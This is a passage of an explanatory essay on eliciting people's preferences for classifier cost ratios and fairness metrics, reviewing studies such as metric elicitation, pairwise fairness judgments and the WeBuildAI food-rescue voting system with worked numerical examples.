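| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 |

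Plain labels, such as "labelled high risk" and "didn't reoffend", helped the most. The flow chart was the only other change that made a statistically significant difference to the total, although people did not find it easier to understand than the labelled table.

Even with the flow chart, the average person got about two questions wrong, though the answers were on the screen or followed from simple arithmetic. Judging a tradeoff requires reading the numbers correctly and then deciding how much they matter. Someone who consistently mixes up the two kinds of error will appear to have a ratio of 1/7 instead of 7, and the search won't detect the mistake.

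Accurate numbers can also make one option look better. Some of the breast cancer subjects asked for percentages within each group, such as the share of cancer patients whom the system catches. B's share is 15 percentage points better than A's (90 per cent against 75), and its false positive rate is 19 points worse (25 per cent against 6), which looks like a fairly even trade. In counts per 1,000 people, B produces 30 fewer false negatives and 150 more false positives, which looks much less favourable to B. Both descriptions are correct, but the percentages within groups don't show that there are four times as many negatives as positives.

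*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions (2026)* objects to these percentages for a different reason. A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know whether the patient is ill, so the share of flagged patients who are ill is closer to what she needs than error rates among the ill and the healthy. That share is 75 per cent for A and 47 per cent for B, which might well push respondents towards A.

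Respondents could also choose from more than two options at once. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy (2025)* proposes showing people a curve of possible tradeoffs between privacy and accuracy and asking them to pick their favourite point. If a doctor could reliably pick her favourite from 100 thresholds, that one choice would be as informative as six or seven pairwise comparisons. But she would have to understand the curve, and people already struggle with a table of four numbers.

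### Danger, money and delay

A confusion matrix counts all false negatives equally, but people consider some worse than others. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation (2025)* asked participants to rate an AI system that looks for people near railway tracks. Their ratings of its misses depended strongly on how much danger the missed person was in. Similarly, some of the breast cancer subjects said they would have chosen differently if they had known the stage of the cancers. A single ratio of 7 averages over whatever mix of tumours a respondent imagined.

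People also care about things other than errors, so they could value two systems with identical confusion matrices very differently. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction? (2026)*, respondents chose between hiring systems in a discrete choice experiment. Each extra percentage point of errors lowered the probability of choosing a system by 1.4 percentage points, while having a human make the final decision raised it by 27. A human final decision was therefore worth about 19 percentage points of error, nearly the whole range that respondents saw (10 to 30 per cent).

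*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cover features such as money and delay. Its metric is a weighted sum of the classifier's accuracy on each class and any number of extra costs and benefits. The analyst takes the accuracy on one class as the reference and runs a separate search for the weight of each other term relative to it. In each search, the person compares classifiers that trade the reference accuracy against that term.

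They tested this only on synthetic data, with simulated respondents. The search took 120 questions with two classes and two extra features, and 200 with three classes and three extra features. These totals match the earlier formula, since a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten halvings, or 40 questions, for each of the three or five weights. The method recovered the true weights to two decimal places. A tolerance of 0.05 would have halved the number of questions, but 60 or 100 is still a lot for a busy doctor to answer.

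The simulations also assumed that the analyst knew exactly how much accuracy would be lost for each saving in money or time, and that this relationship followed a quarter of an ellipse. A hospital choosing between three products has no such curve. The metric must also be linear, which may be wrong for delay. A patient may not care whether a result takes one second or ten, but may care a great deal whether it takes one week or ten.

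Bhateja and colleagues warn that the method learns the preferences of whoever answers the questions, and a doctor who wants to see as many patients as possible may value speed more than her patients do. They add that she could also blame the algorithm for her own choice. They recommend explaining the method to the people it affects, but also encrypting the learned weights as far as possible, partly because a leak could bring bad publicity. Encryption would prevent the public scrutiny that Philadelphia's researchers valued.

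## Learning which fairness metric people prefer

Stakeholders who care about differences between groups need a fairness metric as well as a cost ratio. The usual metrics conflict when base rates differ, so someone has to choose between them. Researchers have tried to learn this choice by finding which metric on a list best fits a person's answers, by fitting weights to several gaps between groups, and by asking which individuals deserve the same treatment. Results vary widely across studies. Others would start from how decisions affect people rather than from a metric.

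### Picking a metric from a list

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) tested how well four fairness metrics matched lay people's judgments. Each question showed ten imaginary people of different races and genders, each person's actual outcome, and the predictions of two algorithms with the same overall accuracy. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory.

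There were 9,262 possible questions. In simulations, identifying a person's metric took at least 600 questions in random order, but about 20 when the software chose each question based on earlier answers. The software starts by giving each of the four metrics a 25 per cent probability. After each answer, it raises the probability of the metrics under which that answer was more likely, then asks the question likely to be most informative. It allows for random error in the answers.

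Suppose someone who follows equal selection rates would call the first algorithm more discriminatory 80 per cent of the time, and someone who follows any of the other three metrics would do so 40 per cent of the time. If a participant calls it more discriminatory, the probability that she follows equal selection rates rises from 25 to 40 per cent. Four such answers would bring it to 84 per cent. The researchers counted a participant as matched to a metric if its probability ended above 80 per cent.

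One task was about predicting crime and the other about predicting skin cancer. A hundred workers on Mechanical Turk did each.

| Metric matched | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal shares of wrong flags among those flagged | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

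Srivastava and colleagues expected most people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime, and equal accuracy for cancer, but both predictions were wrong.

Participants may have favored equal selection rates because these rates are the easiest to see. A participant can compare how many people in each group an algorithm flags without checking what happened to those people. To test this, the researchers showed some participants the calculated gaps on all four metrics. On the crime task, 17 of 20 participants still made choices that matched equal selection rates, but on the cancer task only 9 of 20 did. The researchers call both results a majority, which is wrong for the cancer task.

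The probabilities are also relative to the metrics on the list. The researchers removed equal selection rates, added two other metrics and tested 50 people on each task. Half of those on the crime task still matched some metric with a probability above 80 per cent. If these people resembled the first sample, at least 30 per cent of them would have matched equal selection rates if it had been on the list. A confident match therefore shows that a metric fits better than the others listed, but not that the person has it in mind.

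Because the two algorithms were always equally accurate, the answers don't show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. A separate survey offered three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, the next for 90 per cent of women and 92 per cent of men, and the last for 86 per cent of each. Choosing the last meant accepting more errors for both women and men to make their error rates equal. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when the stakes were high, as with skin cancer, than when they were low, as with flu.

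*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to the whole approach because it assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the right metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness, a claim that no survey can establish.

### Fitting weights to errors and gaps

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend metric elicitation to cover both errors and fairness. With two outcomes and two groups, their metric is

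cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × |FPR gap| + b₂ × |FNR gap|).

FPR and FNR are the overall false positive and false negative rates, and each gap is the difference in that rate between the two groups. The a weights set how much each kind of error matters, and the b weights set how much each gap matters. The tradeoff parameter λ runs from 0 (only errors count) to 1 (only gaps count).

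Suppose a hospital is choosing between three screening tests. Each test has a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both groups of patients, and each group has 100 sick patients. A doctor weights the false positive rate at 0.6 and the false negative rate at 0.8, and the only gap between the groups she cares about is in false negative rates.

| Test | Missed in group 1 | Missed in group 2 | Cost if λ = 0.1 | Cost if λ = 0.5 |
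|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 0.272 | 0.240 |
| Y | 25 | 25 | 0.288 | 0.160 |
| Z | 30 | 30 | 0.324 | 0.180 |

She prefers X if λ is 0.1 and Y if it is 0.5. When λ is 0.5, she also prefers Z to X, although Z misses 20 more patients in group 1 and finds no additional patients in group 2.

The absolute values make the metric nonlinear in the groups' error rates. Missing five more patients in group 1 narrows the gap when starting from X but widens it when starting from Z, so no fixed weight on group 1's false negative rate can represent both effects. Removing the absolute values would make the metric linear, but then a gap in one direction would count as a benefit.

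The search described in the previous section works only for linear metrics (and some ratios of them). Hiranandani and colleagues get round this by asking questions for which they already know the direction of every gap, since the metric is linear as long as no gap changes direction. The procedure has three steps:

1. To find the error weights, the person compares classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups. The gaps are zero, so only a₁ and a₂ affect her answers.
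2. To find the gap weights, one group gets a classifier that flags everybody, with a false positive rate of 100 per cent and a false negative rate of 0. The other group's false positive rate can't be higher and its false negative rate can't be lower, so the direction of both gaps is known. The person compares different classifiers for this other group. The search is then repeated with a classifier that flags nobody, and the two results, together with the known error weights, determine b₁ and b₂.
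3. To find λ, one group's decisions come from a coin toss, and the other group gets a classifier with error rates at least as high. The software works out which such classifier would be optimal for each possible λ, and the person's comparisons lead the search to hers.

These are odd questions to put to a doctor, who might have to say which of two screening programmes is better when both flag every member of one group. By the researchers' formula, the method also needs about 550 comparisons for two outcomes and two groups at a tolerance of 0.001, and about 68,000 for five outcomes and five groups.

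This wasn't an obstacle in their experiments because the respondents were simulated. The method closely recovered 100 random metrics for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups. Hiranandani later extended it to quadratic metrics, which can penalise one large gap more than several small ones. But the only test with people in that thesis was the breast cancer task, which didn't involve groups.

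Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a metric learned from one dataset can be used on another if the expert believes the tradeoffs are the same. This is risky because the weights apply to rates, not numbers of people. If we ignore the gaps, the doctor's weights of 0.6 and 0.8 imply that missing one sick person is as bad as 5.3 false alarms when 20 per cent of the people screened are sick. When only 5 per cent are sick, the same weights imply that it is as bad as 25 false alarms.

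### Judging pairs of people

Group metrics don't measure whether two similar defendants get the same decision. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines fairness as treating similar individuals similarly, and assumes that a measure of similarity for the task is available. It usually isn't, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says obstacles of this kind are so serious that individual fairness might never be practical. One way forward is to ask people for simpler judgments. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts struggle to say how similar two people are, but can more easily say whether they are equally deserving.

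*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) turns stakeholders' judgments about pairs of people into constraints on a classifier. A stakeholder compares two people, A and B, and can say that they should be treated alike, that A should be treated at least as well as B, the reverse, or that any treatment is acceptable. If A and B should be treated alike, their probabilities of being flagged may differ by at most a chosen margin. For example, a margin of 0.3 allows the classifier to flag A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, but a margin of 0.1 does not.

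The training algorithm enforces these constraints by changing the penalties for errors on individual people. If the model flags A too often compared with B, the algorithm raises the penalty for flagging A, lowers the penalty for flagging B and trains the model again. After many rounds, it outputs a random mixture of all the models it has trained. In effect, a judgment about two people gives each of them a different ratio of false-positive to false-negative penalties.

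Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two in each pair should be treated equally. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and charge severity, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They got no guidance about fairness, so they could, for instance, ignore race or discount the criminal records of people from heavily policed groups.

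Without any constraints, the best model had an error rate of about 32 per cent. Some students' judgments hardly raised this rate, while others' raised it towards 50 per cent. Error rates tended to be higher with more constraints (the correlation was 0.69), but they differed by nearly 8 percentage points even among students who had chosen about 16.

The students produced 1,432 constraints. When Jung and colleagues pooled them, they found that the model could keep its lowest error rate while violating them by about 25 per cent on average. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. Only those constraints would change the model's decisions, because it already satisfied the others without having them imposed. If a developer discarded them, the students' judgments would have no effect on the model.

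The judgments also only concern how people are treated relative to one another. Jung and colleagues recall a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. A classifier that flags every defendant satisfies every demand for equal treatment. The method therefore still needs a cost ratio to weigh wrongly flagging someone against wrongly failing to flag them. In this experiment the ratio was 1, because the algorithm minimised the overall error rate, which counts both errors equally.

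### Custom metrics and strict limits

In a more recent study, people could choose almost every part of the fairness test. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people without AI expertise and analysed the answers of 26. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model that rated German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which of 20 features the model shouldn't discriminate on, picked one of eight metrics for each (or made up their own), and set a limit on how far the model could depart from perfect fairness.

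The 26 people chose six features on average. Gender, age and being a foreign worker were among the most popular, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone. In total, they made 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. The most common metric, chosen 31 times, was counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if only that feature changes. Custom metrics came next, with 28, and most of these combined existing metrics. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and ten changed their ranking of the features when the researchers let them reconsider.

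None of Luo and colleagues' participants chose demographic parity, which had matched 80 and 73 per cent of Srivastava and colleagues' participants. Luo and colleagues' study was about loans and Srivastava and colleagues' was about crime and cancer, but the questions differed even more than the subjects. Srivastava and colleagues' participants looked at predictions and picked the more discriminatory algorithm, which is easy to do by counting flags. Luo and colleagues' participants read an explanation of each metric, including its strengths and limitations, and picked a principle. The same person could plausibly count flags when comparing algorithms and still reject demographic parity after reading an explanation of it.

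Luo and colleagues' participants also set stricter limits than experts usually do. The average limit was 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness on age, and 3.2 per cent for equal error rates between foreign workers and others. Experts often allow a difference of 10 per cent, and an American legal benchmark allows 20 per cent. But limits on custom metrics ranged from 0.5 to 40 per cent, so the participants shared no standard that a lender could adopt.

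The participants set these strict limits without having to accept fewer loans or more defaults in exchange, so a limit of 3 per cent may only mean that they dislike unfairness. Such limits can also be impossible to check. Suppose a lender tests a model on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and the model's true approval rate is 80 per cent in both. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3.2 percentage points in the observed approval rates over half the time.

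A much larger study did require participants to make tradeoffs. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose between two job-matching models 20 times. Each question showed ten applicants with their race, their expertise, whether they had been hired, and both models' predictions. The researchers fitted a random utility model to each person's choices, with weights on four measures of performance and three of fairness, then grouped people with similar weights into five clusters.

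The two largest clusters, with 89 per cent of the participants, showed no particular preference for or against any fairness metric. The other three clusters had only 41, 29 and 22 members, and disagreed about which fairness metrics mattered.

These results don't establish that 89 per cent of people are indifferent to fairness. In every question, the two models gave different predictions for only two of the ten applicants, and both were right about the other eight. In about half the questions, one model was right about everybody and the other made two mistakes. That leaves roughly ten choices per person in which both models made a mistake, which is very little data for estimating seven weights. The metrics also overlap, since wrongly predicting that a black applicant won't be hired lowers accuracy, sensitivity and two of the fairness metrics at once. Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that they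 couldn't tell whether people valued sensitivity itself or equal sensitivity across races.

The sample was also unusual, in that almost 95 per cent of participants said they had experience developing machine learning models and 89 per cent were white. The names of the metrics can also mislead readers who compare the two studies. This one used "counterfactual fairness" to mean the share of all applicants who both had high expertise and were predicted to be hired, which has little to do with changing one feature of an application.

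### Weights that nobody has stated

If people disagree this much, a developer could let each stakeholder put weight on several metrics and look for a compromise. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, offer eight metrics for this purpose. These differ in whether they compare individuals or groups, whether they treat existing differences in merit as legitimate, and whether they cover everyone or only people who truly qualify. All eight are ratios between a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one, so 1 means parity and 0.8 corresponds to the American "80 per cent rule". Training then minimises

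prediction loss − λ × (weighted sum of the eight ratios).

Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with three stakeholders in the COMPAS case: public safety advocates, civil rights organisations and social workers. They assigned each a metric after reading the literature, and they call the assignments hypothetical. No advocate or social worker took part. With all the weight on the public safety advocates' metric, the model reached a ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 94.3 per cent. It reached 0.95 and 96.1 per cent with the civil rights organisations' metric, and 0.96 and 93.0 per cent with the social workers' metric.

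The small loss of accuracy is also doubtful. Their model was right 96.6 per cent of the time before they added any fairness term, whereas Jung and colleagues' best model for the COMPAS data was right about 68 per cent of the time. The inputs probably revealed the outcome in some form, in which case the loss of accuracy from adding fairness would be different in a real court.

Weights can also have unexpected effects. In one experiment on COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues divided the weight between a group metric and an individual one. When nearly all the weight was already on the group metric, moving the rest to it made the model worse on both metrics, so even someone who cared only about the group metric would have done better to leave some weight on the individual one. Stakeholders can't be expected to know this in advance, so they need to see the resulting models before they commit to their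 weights.

### Asking about consequences instead

Gupta and colleagues also want stakeholders to see the options first, but they argue that describing those options by error rates and selection rates leaves out how decisions affect people. They would have developers start with utilities, meaning the benefit or harm of each combination of decision and outcome. Developers would then use a theory of justice to combine the groups' average utilities into a single score. A Rawlsian score depends only on the worst-off group, while an egalitarian one penalises any gap between groups.

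The three screening tests show why this might matter. Suppose a missed diagnosis does 1 unit of harm in group 1 and 2 units in group 2, where people have fewer chances to be diagnosed later.

| Test | Harm to group 1 | Harm to group 2 | Total harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Y | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Z | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Test Y has equal false negative rates, but group 2 suffers twice as much harm. Someone who chose equal false negative rates from a list could easily miss this. Metrics are also hard to understand, and nine of Luo and colleagues' participants said learning about them took considerable time and effort.

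However, knowing the consequences doesn't settle which test is fairest. X does the least total harm, while Y is best for the worse-off group and has the smallest gap. An egalitarian would rank Z above X, although Z only adds harm. The doctor with a λ of 0.5 made the same choice using error rates, so replacing metrics with consequences doesn't remove this problem.

Luo and colleagues excluded four of their 30 participants because those four wanted to discuss which information the model should use to judge whether someone can afford a loan, not whether its results were equal. A questionnaire about harms would not have captured this concern either.

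A more practical objection is that consequences are hard to predict. The German credit data record whether applicants were good risks, but not how being refused credit affected them. Gupta and colleagues had to choose the utilities themselves for all five of their datasets, and they stress that the figures are not recommendations. They would like developers to measure utilities, but this can require something like the randomised trial Mexico ran for PROGRESA. Even in that trial, the results depended on how the researchers measured gains.

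Consequences are harder to audit too. An auditor can calculate selection rates from a list of decisions. Error rates also require outcomes, which are often missing for people who were jailed or refused a loan. Utilities require all of this plus an estimate of harm, which may come from the organisation under investigation. A hospital that wanted to keep test X could claim that a missed diagnosis does three times as much harm in group 1 as in group 2. Each group would then suffer 30 units of harm, with no gap between them. The hospital's records of decisions and diagnoses couldn't disprove this, but they would show that the test misses 10 per cent of sick patients in one group and 30 per cent in the other.

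Gupta and colleagues don't reject metrics altogether, and note that their framework reproduces some standard ones if the utilities take a particular form. It therefore seems best to ask people about consequences and then translate their answers into a metric that outsiders can check. If stakeholders agree that a missed diagnosis is twice as harmful in group 2 and want equal harm per sick patient, the hospital can promise to keep group 2's false negative rate at half of group 1's. It would have to revise the promise if missed cases in group 2 became easier to diagnose later. It is still unclear whether people would answer questions about harm more consistently than questions about metrics, because none of these studies asked the same people about both metrics and consequences.

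## WeBuildAI: a model of each stakeholder, combined by vote

Fitting one set of weights to a whole group hides disagreements between its members. In WeBuildAI, each stakeholder instead builds a small model of their own priorities. For each decision, the models rank the options and a voting rule combines the rankings. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested the method with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh.

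The charity collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, dispatchers could have more than 100 donations to place, and they often chose whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind. As a result, 20 per cent of recipients got 70 per cent of donations. The charity wanted to distribute food more fairly, but worried that this would make volunteers drive further.

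The algorithm ranks recipients for each donation rather than classifying them. Its objective is missing the same kind of information as a classifier's, because past deliveries can't show how many extra minutes of driving are worthwhile to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Each donation goes to exactly one recipient, so the cost ratio doesn't affect the choice, as is true under any fixed quota. The charity still has to decide how much worse it is to pass over one recipient than another, which is what the weights behind PROGRESA's ranking determined. A hospital could apply the method to a decision classifier by having the stakeholder models rank thresholds instead of food pantries.

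### From answers to weights

Lee and colleagues drew the models' features from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The eight features were travel time, the recipient's number of clients, local income, local poverty, local access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and whether the food was a common type. They left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have guessed the clients' race, sex or age from them.

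Each participant then spent an hour answering 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two imaginary recipients and asked which should get the donation. A random utility model turned the answers into a weight for each feature. Suppose a volunteer's answers give

V = −0.04 × (minutes of driving) + 0.03 × (poverty rate in per cent).

A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 15 per cent poverty has a value of 0.05, and one 25 minutes away in an area with 45 per cent poverty has a value of 0.35, so the model ranks the second pantry higher. This volunteer would accept 0.75 minutes of extra driving per percentage point of poverty (0.03 divided by 0.04), or up to 22.5 minutes for a difference of 30 points.

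In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They gave points to different values of each feature, such as more points for a higher poverty rate, and tested the rules on a few pairs. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

Finally, participants answered 50 new questions, and a researcher showed them how well each of their two models had predicted the answers. They also went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants chose a model before learning which was which. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

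For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models correctly predicted 83 per cent of answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. This test favours the learned models because they had been trained on the same type of question, often more recently than the person had written the rules. Some learned models did badly. One volunteer's was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for her own rules.

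### Rules and comparisons bring out different priorities

One of the charity's employees had two models with different priorities. The comparisons reminded her of daily operations, so the model learned from them emphasised travel time. When she wrote rules for the other model, she thought about ideals and gave more weight to income and poverty. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

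A volunteer had favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others, then decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. A shelter director kept his written rules although they predicted only 76 per cent of his answers, compared with 90 per cent for his learned model. He believed that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. Predictive accuracy can't show whether he was right, because it is measured by taking those choices as correct.

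Lee and colleagues conclude that the way people build a model may influence the beliefs it captures, with rules encouraging idealism and comparisons encouraging realism. Their evidence is a small number of interviews. Everyone also started with comparisons, so some of the differences could have come from having more time to think before writing rules.

### Combining 23 models

The Borda rule gives each option points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. With m options, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. In Lee and colleagues' example, one voter ranks three options a > b > c and another ranks them b > c > a. If both are honest, the scores are:

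- a: 2 + 0 = 2
- b: 1 + 2 = 3
- c: 0 + 1 = 1

The final order is b, a, c. The voters are evenly split between a and b, but b wins because the voter who prefers a ranks b second, while the voter who prefers b ranks a last. Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, but Lee and colleagues thought this was virtually impossible here because each model votes on many unpredictable donations.

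All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged the shares participants proposed, then divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

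Participants gave the most votes to the staff because the staff run the whole operation, and the fewest to donors because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Each employee therefore had more votes than all six donors together. When the employee with two conflicting models chose the one that emphasised travel time, she decided how 15 per cent of the votes would be cast.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The other participants had volunteered in response to an email, and all but one were white. Of the 23 people who began, 15 completed all the individual sessions over a year. The other eight left after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules changed,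 but the final algorithm still included their models.

The software showed dispatchers the 12 highest-ranked recipients, each with its Borda score and its average rank in each group, and left the final choice to them. Often none of the 12 was any group's first choice. This can happen because the Borda rule gives high scores to options that most models rank fairly high, even if no model ranks them first.

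### Why the researchers chose the Borda rule

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a statistical argument for the rule. In virtual democracy, models of people vote in their place, so nobody has to hold an election for each donation. But the models make mistakes. In the food project, they predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. A good voting rule should therefore produce the same result from the predicted rankings as from people's true rankings.

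Kahng and colleagues use the Mallows model to describe mistakes in the predicted rankings. Each pair of options in the wrong order makes a predicted ranking less likely, multiplying its probability by a constant φ. If φ is 0.25, a stakeholder's model swaps two neighbouring options 20 per cent of the time, but hardly ever swaps options at opposite ends of a ranking.

Suppose 100 stakeholders rank ten pantries. Pantry P is first and pantry Q second for 55 of them, while the other 45 rank Q first and P last, so a majority prefers P to Q. But the models of about 11 of the 55 will swap the two, and almost none of the other 45 models will make the opposite mistake. Q then beats P by about 56 to 44 in the predicted rankings, so any rule that follows the majority will rank Q above P instead. Under the Borda rule, P has 495 points in the true rankings (55 × 9) and Q has 845 (55 × 8 + 45 × 9). Mistakes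 of this size can't close that gap, so Q stays ahead.

Kahng and colleagues prove that every rule in a large family based on pairwise majorities can fail in this way. They also prove that under the Borda rule, the chance of reversing two options shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows, provided the gap between the options' average scores is wide enough. This makes the Borda rule stable but doesn't guarantee that it picks the right option. In the example, P loses to Q even if every prediction is perfect, although 55 of 100 people consider P the best pantry.

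The guarantee is also weaker for the food charity than the theorem might suggest. The researchers' simulations used 100 equally weighted voters, but the charity had 23 models with very unequal weights. By a standard formula for weighted samples (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares), those 23 models are equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted voters.

The proof also assumes that models make mistakes independently. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, reports that several participants preferred mid-sized recipients, because one donation is a carload of food. A linear model can't represent this, since its score can only rise, fall or stay the same as recipient size increases. More complex models did worse because there was too little data to train them. When several people's models get mid-sized recipients wrong for the same reason, adding up their votes doesn't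 cancel the mistakes.

Neither WeBuildAI nor the related designs below used a language model, but one could interview a stakeholder about why size matters, then rank recipients on that person's behalf without a linear formula. Developers could test it as Lee and colleagues tested their models, on new questions that the person had also answered. They would also need to check whether it made similar mistakes for different people. If all 23 stand-ins relied on the same language model, they might share its biases, and no voting rule could correct an error that appeared in all their rankings.

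### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had received over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one recipient gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
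| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median local household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm distributed food more equally than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, and the typical trip was shorter. The dispatchers' unequal allocation was therefore not necessary to keep trips short. Anyone who values both equity and short trips should prefer the algorithm's results, however they weigh the two.

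These figures come from a simulation, which may make the algorithm look better than it would in practice. The simulation considered only recipients that were open and handled the type of food, but it couldn't show whether they would have accepted the donation or whether a volunteer would have made the trip. Dispatchers had to deal with recipients who declined and volunteers who were unavailable.

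The comparison also doesn't show that voting helped. Two of the features were how recently and how often a recipient had been given food, so almost any rule that favoured neglected recipients would have made the distribution more equal. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. Comparing the vote with a single formula that used everyone's average weights, or with the employees' models alone, could have shown whether voting made a difference.

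Participants approved of the process, and everyone interviewed said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but learned that some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Kahng adds that the staff may have liked the well-designed interface rather than the Borda rule.

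### Driving dilemmas and kidney exchange

The food project built on an earlier system for self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used answers from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car should hit if its brakes fail and it can't avoid everyone. The dataset had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

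A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency. The researchers learned a model of each person, as in WeBuildAI, but therefore combined the models into one summary model before any decision arose. They prove that with such a summary, the option with the highest value wins, or at least ties for first place, under the Borda rule and most other common voting rules.

This makes the choice of voting rule irrelevant, but only because the summary has removed most of the disagreement between people. If each pantry in the earlier example had a single value, the model could no longer represent 55 people who rank P first and 45 who rank it last. Kahng and colleagues warn that the summary may lose significant accuracy. They could avoid using a summary because the charity had few voters and didn't need answers in a fraction of a second.

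In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system by Freedman and colleagues that uses public preferences to choose between possible sets of swaps. In that study, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and their answers produced a weight for each type. The algorithm first matches as many patients as possible and uses the weights only to break ties, so public opinion cannot reduce the number of transplants.

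The weights are hard to interpret, though. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times the old patient's. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this doesn't make the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable to society. Almost everyone could share a preference that each considers slight.

The distinction can change who gets a kidney. Suppose one set of swaps would treat three patients with weights of 9, 1 and 1, and another would treat three with weights of 3 each. If the weights are added, the first set wins by 11 to 9. In the logistic random utility model, however, an option's value is the logarithm of its weight. Adding the logarithms gives 2.2 for the first set and 3.3 for the second, so the second wins. The workers compared individual patients, not groups of three, so their answers can't determine which total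 is right.

### Compromise rules instead of votes

The Borda rule uses only the order of each person's preferences, so a second choice counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the first or almost as bad as the last. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a framework that also uses the strength of preferences. Each stakeholder has a score from 0 to 1 for every combination of action and outcome, such as granting a loan that the applicant then fails to repay. A prediction model estimates how likely each outcome is, which gives the expected score of each action for each stakeholder. A compromise rule then chooses the action.

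Here is an invented example for one loan application, comparing two of their compromise rules with the Borda rule. Maximin chooses the action whose lowest score is highest, and Nash social welfare chooses the action whose scores have the highest product.

| | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Lowest score | Product | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.171 | 4 |
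| Smaller loan | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.111 | 3 |
| No loan | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 2 |

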